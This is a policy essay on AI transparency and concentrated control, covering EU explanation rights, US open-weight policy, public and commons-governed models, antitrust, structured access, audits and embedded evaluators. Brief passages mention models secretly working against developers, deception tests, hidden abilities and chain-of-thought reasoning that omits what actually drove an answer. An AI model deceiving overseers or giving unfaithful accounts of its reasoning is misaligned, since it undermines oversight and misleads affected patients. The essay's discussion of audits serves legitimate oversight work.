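Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Rule | Who receives the information | Applies from | Does an open licence lift it? |
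|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | 2 August 2025 | Partly, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III uses | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex I products | The organisation using the system | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Article 86 | The person affected | 2 August 2026 | No |

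The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a hospital might argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court decides, a patient can't be sure that her right to an explanation already applies.

A system already in use when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an old system for years without meeting Articles 13 and 14. The Commission can also limit how these articles apply to medical devices if device law already gives equal protection, and must adopt the detailed rules by August 2027.

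### A refused phone contract

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives a stronger right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman known in the case as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. It had sent her a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had kept her from getting the contract.

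In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. She went to the Vienna Administrative Court, whose expert recommended giving her:

- the personal data the company had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she had received for each factor;
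- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated assessment worked and of its result. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the calculation was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement.

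The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

The ruling also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

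The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had taken nearly the opposite view. It upheld the use of a secret formula partly because Loomis could check the facts that went into his score. The Court of Justice treats the right to check such facts as one CK has in addition to her right to an explanation.

### What the ruling implies for published weights

The judges didn't consider published weights, so applying their reasoning to weights is an inference. By that reasoning, a hospital would not be giving a refused patient an explanation if it sent her a link to Kimi K3's files, because they amount to a very complex formula. Printing out every multiplication behind the model's answer wouldn't be an explanation either, because that would be a detailed description of the steps.

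The hospital could do better by running the model again with different test results, whether the model is open or closed. It might find that the advice changed once the patient's kidney score reached 30, and tell her so. Because the model's answers can vary, the hospital would have to repeat each run and report how often the advice changed.

Sending the patient the model's written reasoning would be riskier, since the law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that such reasoning often omits what changed the answer, so a hospital that sent it unchecked might give her a clear and concise but false account.

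Publishing a model's weights would be more useful for checking an explanation than for providing one. CK had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. With public weights and the hospital's records, a patient's expert could test whether a kidney score of 30 changed the advice. The developer couldn't claim secrecy for weights it had published, though the hospital might still claim it for its own instructions to the model.

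The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The right might therefore apply at a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the model, but probably not at one whose doctors weigh its advice independently. Under the GDPR, fully automated decisions based on health data also require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

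### What American regulators ask of medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices for safety and effectiveness. Most manufacturers show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of the riskiest devices must provide stronger evidence, usually including clinical studies. In nonbinding principles, the FDA encourages manufacturers to tell users about a model's logic when that information is available. It doesn't require manufacturers to publish weights or explain individual outputs to patients.

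This is close to London's view that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system by its measured results. But equivalence to an older device is much weaker evidence than a trial such as MASAI, so FDA clearance alone doesn't show that patients do better with the system.

Explanation matters more for software that advises clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. A short rule list like the one CORELS produced could easily meet the review condition. Publishing a neural network's weights almost certainly wouldn't be enough, because a doctor couldn't tell from them why the software made a recommendation.

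No federal law gives Americans a general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but some laws cover particular kinds of decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and federal benefits law requires employers' health plans to do the same when they refuse a claim. A patient could therefore have a right to reasons when her health plan refuses to pay for a drug, but no equivalent federal right when her hospital gives the last dose to someone else.

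### American policy on open weights in December 2026

Washington's policy on open weights is mainly about dependence on China and the danger of particular models. In September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would address the balance of power between countries more than the power of a few American companies. It could still help smaller firms if it gave them more good models to choose from.

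The ban proposed in the House committees' November report goes further, but it would limit only which models the government and its contractors use, not what anyone may publish.

CAISI's tests of Chinese open models deal with danger more directly, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to affect the release.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
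|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | Public since October | Danger to government systems |
| Ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contracts | Proposed in the House report | Dependence on China, and security |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Before Congress | Power between countries |
| Stricter controls on chip exports to China | Under discussion for the annual defence bill | Power between countries |
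| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Danger from advanced AI |

None of these measures would give a patient an explanation. The chip controls may affect power more than the rules on models would. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. This would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train the open models that companies such as Airbnb rely on.

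Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act may have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues list many subjects on which the new committee chairs have promised oversight, including AI companies, chips and data centres, but not open weights. Business groups are already lobbying on the issue. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies that build on these models would benefit from those savings.

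The FRONTIER Act may have better prospects. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand safety incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. Incident reporting would work less well for open models because their developers may never hear of an incident.

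Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that risk catastrophe. For an open model, officials would have to use that power before the developer published the weights.

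## What else could limit corporate control or supply evidence of safety?

Governments, courts and outside inspectors can limit a company's power over AI, or check its claims about safety, without making it publish its weights. Most of the measures below mainly serve one of these aims.

### What a download doesn't share

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Democratising AI* (2023) that people use the phrase for four different goals:

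- use, which means that more people can apply AI to their own work;
- development, which means that more people can help design and build it;
- benefits, which means that the companies that profit from AI share the gains;
- governance, which means that more people have a say in decisions about it.

Publishing Kimi K3 partly serves the first two goals. A clinic can use the model without permission, though it can't afford the hardware, and engineers can fine-tune it, though few could train its successor. Moonshot AI doesn't share its income with the clinic, but competition among hosting companies lowers the price the clinic pays. Publication does least for governance. Moonshot AI decides whether to publish its next model, and neither the clinic nor a hospital that criminals might attack with that model has a vote.

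Seger and colleagues warn against treating wider access as democratisation. They prioritise governance because the other goals can conflict, and somebody has to decide between them. If the public could vote on releases, it might reject one that gave more people a useful model but also helped attackers.

### Models that the public owns

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compares open models to a free library so large that readers have to hire a private guide to find a book. The paper proposes that governments pay for running and improving models as well as training them. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits would host the models, and institutions accountable to the public would govern them.

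Switzerland has tried this with Apertus, which two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team also published the training code, the checkpoints and the programs that prepare the data.

The larger version learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six calculations per weight per token, training took

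6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

If each accelerator performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, this would take about 4.4 million accelerator-hours, or 22 million dollars at the rental price of 5 dollars an hour assumed earlier. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost, but a small country can afford it. The finished model would be far less capable than Kimi K3, but at 16 bits per weight it would take up 140 gigabytes, so a clinic could run it on one large accelerator for about 44,000 dollars a year.

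Critics expect public AI to be slow, badly managed and open to capture by the companies that supply it. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern but reply that public money also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. But none of those projects had to compete with private products that improve every few months. Attracting users is also a problem. In May 2025 people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month and the nonprofit OLMo 2 7B about 29,000 times.

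Public money can also help the largest companies. Tan and colleagues note that if governments pay to run open models, companies such as Meta gain, because cheaper answers make the applications built on those models more valuable. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, would attach conditions to the money, such as open licences and public governance. Such conditions can't remove every dependence on large companies. For example, the Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus runs on Nvidia's chips.

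### Can a community govern a model?

BigScience, a collaboration rather than a company or government department, released the model BLOOM in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and the model works in 46 languages, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. French research agencies contributed computing time worth about 3 million euros. Working groups of participants made decisions about the data, the model and the licence.

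*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats such projects as commons, which are resources that a community manages by its own rules. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and found eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. The principles include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a say for users in changing the rules, monitoring, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

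BigScience did well on participation, since the people doing the work helped make the rules. It did worse on monitoring and penalties. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, but anyone can download the weights. Unlike a fishing village, which can notice a stranger's boat and exclude its owner, the community can't see what people do with them.

Money is the other weakness. Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of computing power and free-riding, in which people benefit without contributing, among the main threats to such projects. Volunteers could build BLOOM because France lent them a supercomputer, but they would have needed a bigger one every year to keep up with companies.

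### Competition law

Competition authorities can block a merger, stop a company from forcing customers to buy two products together, or ask a court to break up a company. They could, for example, allow Nvidia to buy Hugging Face only if Nvidia promised to treat competitors' models equally, and fine it if it broke the promise. Chatham House describes spreading power over AI as a policy goal comparable to competition law. The AI Now Institute argues that public alternatives won't have a fair chance without much stronger enforcement.

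Enforcing competition law costs little compared with building data centres, but it is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law and set the remedies in September 2025, when he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years to reach that point, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Competition law also allows a company to be dominant if the reason is that it has the best product, and the leading AI companies would say this describes them.

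The same law can discourage companies from cooperating on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, quoted by Lawfare, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop development whenever a model crossed a danger threshold, a court might treat this as two competitors agreeing to withhold a product. Judges condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the effects of others, so the companies couldn't be sure of the outcome. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models, but only ones already on the market. Lawfare suggests they may have set this limit because they feared regulators.

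### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, would grant this protection only to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

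A schedule would correct a weakness of voluntary release, since businesses that had built on Llama had no way to plan for Meta closing its next model. The proposal would also cost taxpayers little, because the companies would supply models they had already trained.

The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to give away. The Manhattan Institute argues that such a zone exists, "even if it is narrow". It may not exist for hacking, where open models trail closed ones by only a few months. An American model published a year after its closed launch would therefore be weaker than what Chinese laboratories already offer, while one published after four months would be about as useful to attackers as GLM-5.3. The zone could be wider for a model that was good at summarising documents but poor at breaking into networks.

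The trade could also strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. It would let them legally act together against distillation, which smaller rivals use to catch up, and any company that didn't want to publish could decline the protection. Somebody would also have to choose the independent evaluators.

### Access without possession

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers keep their models on their own computers and let outsiders use them under controlled conditions. The developer decides what each kind of user can do and prevents users from copying or altering the weights. It might let anyone ask ordinary questions, approved security researchers test for software flaws, and academics inspect some of the model's internal activity. The developer could revoke the access of anyone who abused it the same day.

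Companies already do much of this. Anthropic applied a strict version when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Developers bear the cost, but they also sell the access, so they need little persuading.

With better tools, researchers could do more than ask a model questions. Tan and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that lets scientists change the internal activity of large open models without owning the hardware to run them. The developer of a closed model could offer a similar service, and outsiders could then repeat experiments such as the one on Dallas and Texas.

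The drawback is that the owner decides who gets access and what they can see. It can refuse a critic, or cut her off when her results are embarrassing. Unless someone else sets the conditions, structured access does not reduce the concentration of power and may increase it.

### Confidential white-box audits

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need a model's weights, the ability to fine-tune it, and information about its training and use, not just its answers. Auditors could work on the company's premises or through a secure connection, under contracts that forbid them to reveal secrets.

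White-box access makes searching for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor is looking for inputs that make a medical model give dangerous advice, and the model represents each input as 10,000 numbers. Without the weights, she would have to test a small change to each number separately, which takes 10,000 runs. With the weights, she can calculate the effects of all 10,000 changes at once, with about as much computation as three runs, and use the results to choose the next input. She can also fine-tune the model to find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

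This gives a few people many of the advantages of open release, while the owner can still withdraw the model. Similarly, if a patient had been refused a drug, a court could let its own expert examine a closed model in confidence. But the audit would be only as informative as the available methods, which can't yet explain most answers or rule out behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

Nobody else can repeat a confidential audit, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

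### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. An employee might mention a problem that an outsider would not think to test for.

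The negotiations were harder than the companies' promises suggested. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which covers the same dispute, reports that more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

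Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

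A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, METR, will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms of the other arrangements vary widely.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
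| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
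| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

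Critics soon compared this with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he isn't neutral, but Transluce's own account supports him. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

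In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit any, but agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

METR had similar access in an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, when it spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

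That reason is plausible, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers learned something important that Anthropic might not have told them, and they learned how much was missing. They still can't check whether the hidden evidence supports those conclusions, which matters because METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

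Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and decide how much to show them and whether to invite them back. An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks her to be. Capture could therefore happen again among the evaluators who are supposed to prevent it.

Refusing fees from AI companies helps evaluators stay independent. Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is harder to defend as independent. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over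 five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

Evidence from outside the AI industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

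A government could copy this by charging AI developers a fee and letting a public body assign the evaluators. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people can evaluate an advanced model and no instrument measures its safety in a way that a second auditor can easily check. Officials might also choose evaluators badly or favour a national champion. But evaluators who didn't depend on the company for their next job would be freer to report findings it disliked. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, provides for independent reviews but doesn't specify how they should work, according to РБК-Україна.

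### How the measures compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure. A "No" in the third column isn't always a fault. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that supporters of open weights see it as an advantage that no company can control who uses them.

| Measure | Does it spread power? | Does it help outsiders explain the system? | Can access be withdrawn after harm? | Has it been tried? |
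|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Partly; owners of hardware keep theirs | Yes, for research; rarely for a single decision | No | Yes, widely |
| Public models and computing | Yes, if public funding lasts | Yes, if the release is as full as Apertus | Only from a hosted service, not from downloaded copies | Yes, on a small scale |
| Collective governance | Yes, among the participants | Yes, if they publish data and code | No, once they publish the weights | Yes, with BLOOM |
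| Competition law | Yes, but slowly | No | Doesn't apply | Yes, but rarely against AI developers |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Uncertain; it also helps large companies cooperate | As much as other open-weight releases | No | No |
| Structured access | No | Partly, if it includes internal activity | Yes | Yes, widely |
| Confidential white-box audits | Only if someone independent chooses the auditors | Yes, but only the auditors | Yes | In part, through the embedded programmes |
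| Embedded evaluators | Only if the company can't choose or dismiss them | Partly; the public sees what survives redaction | Yes | Since October 2026, in early forms |
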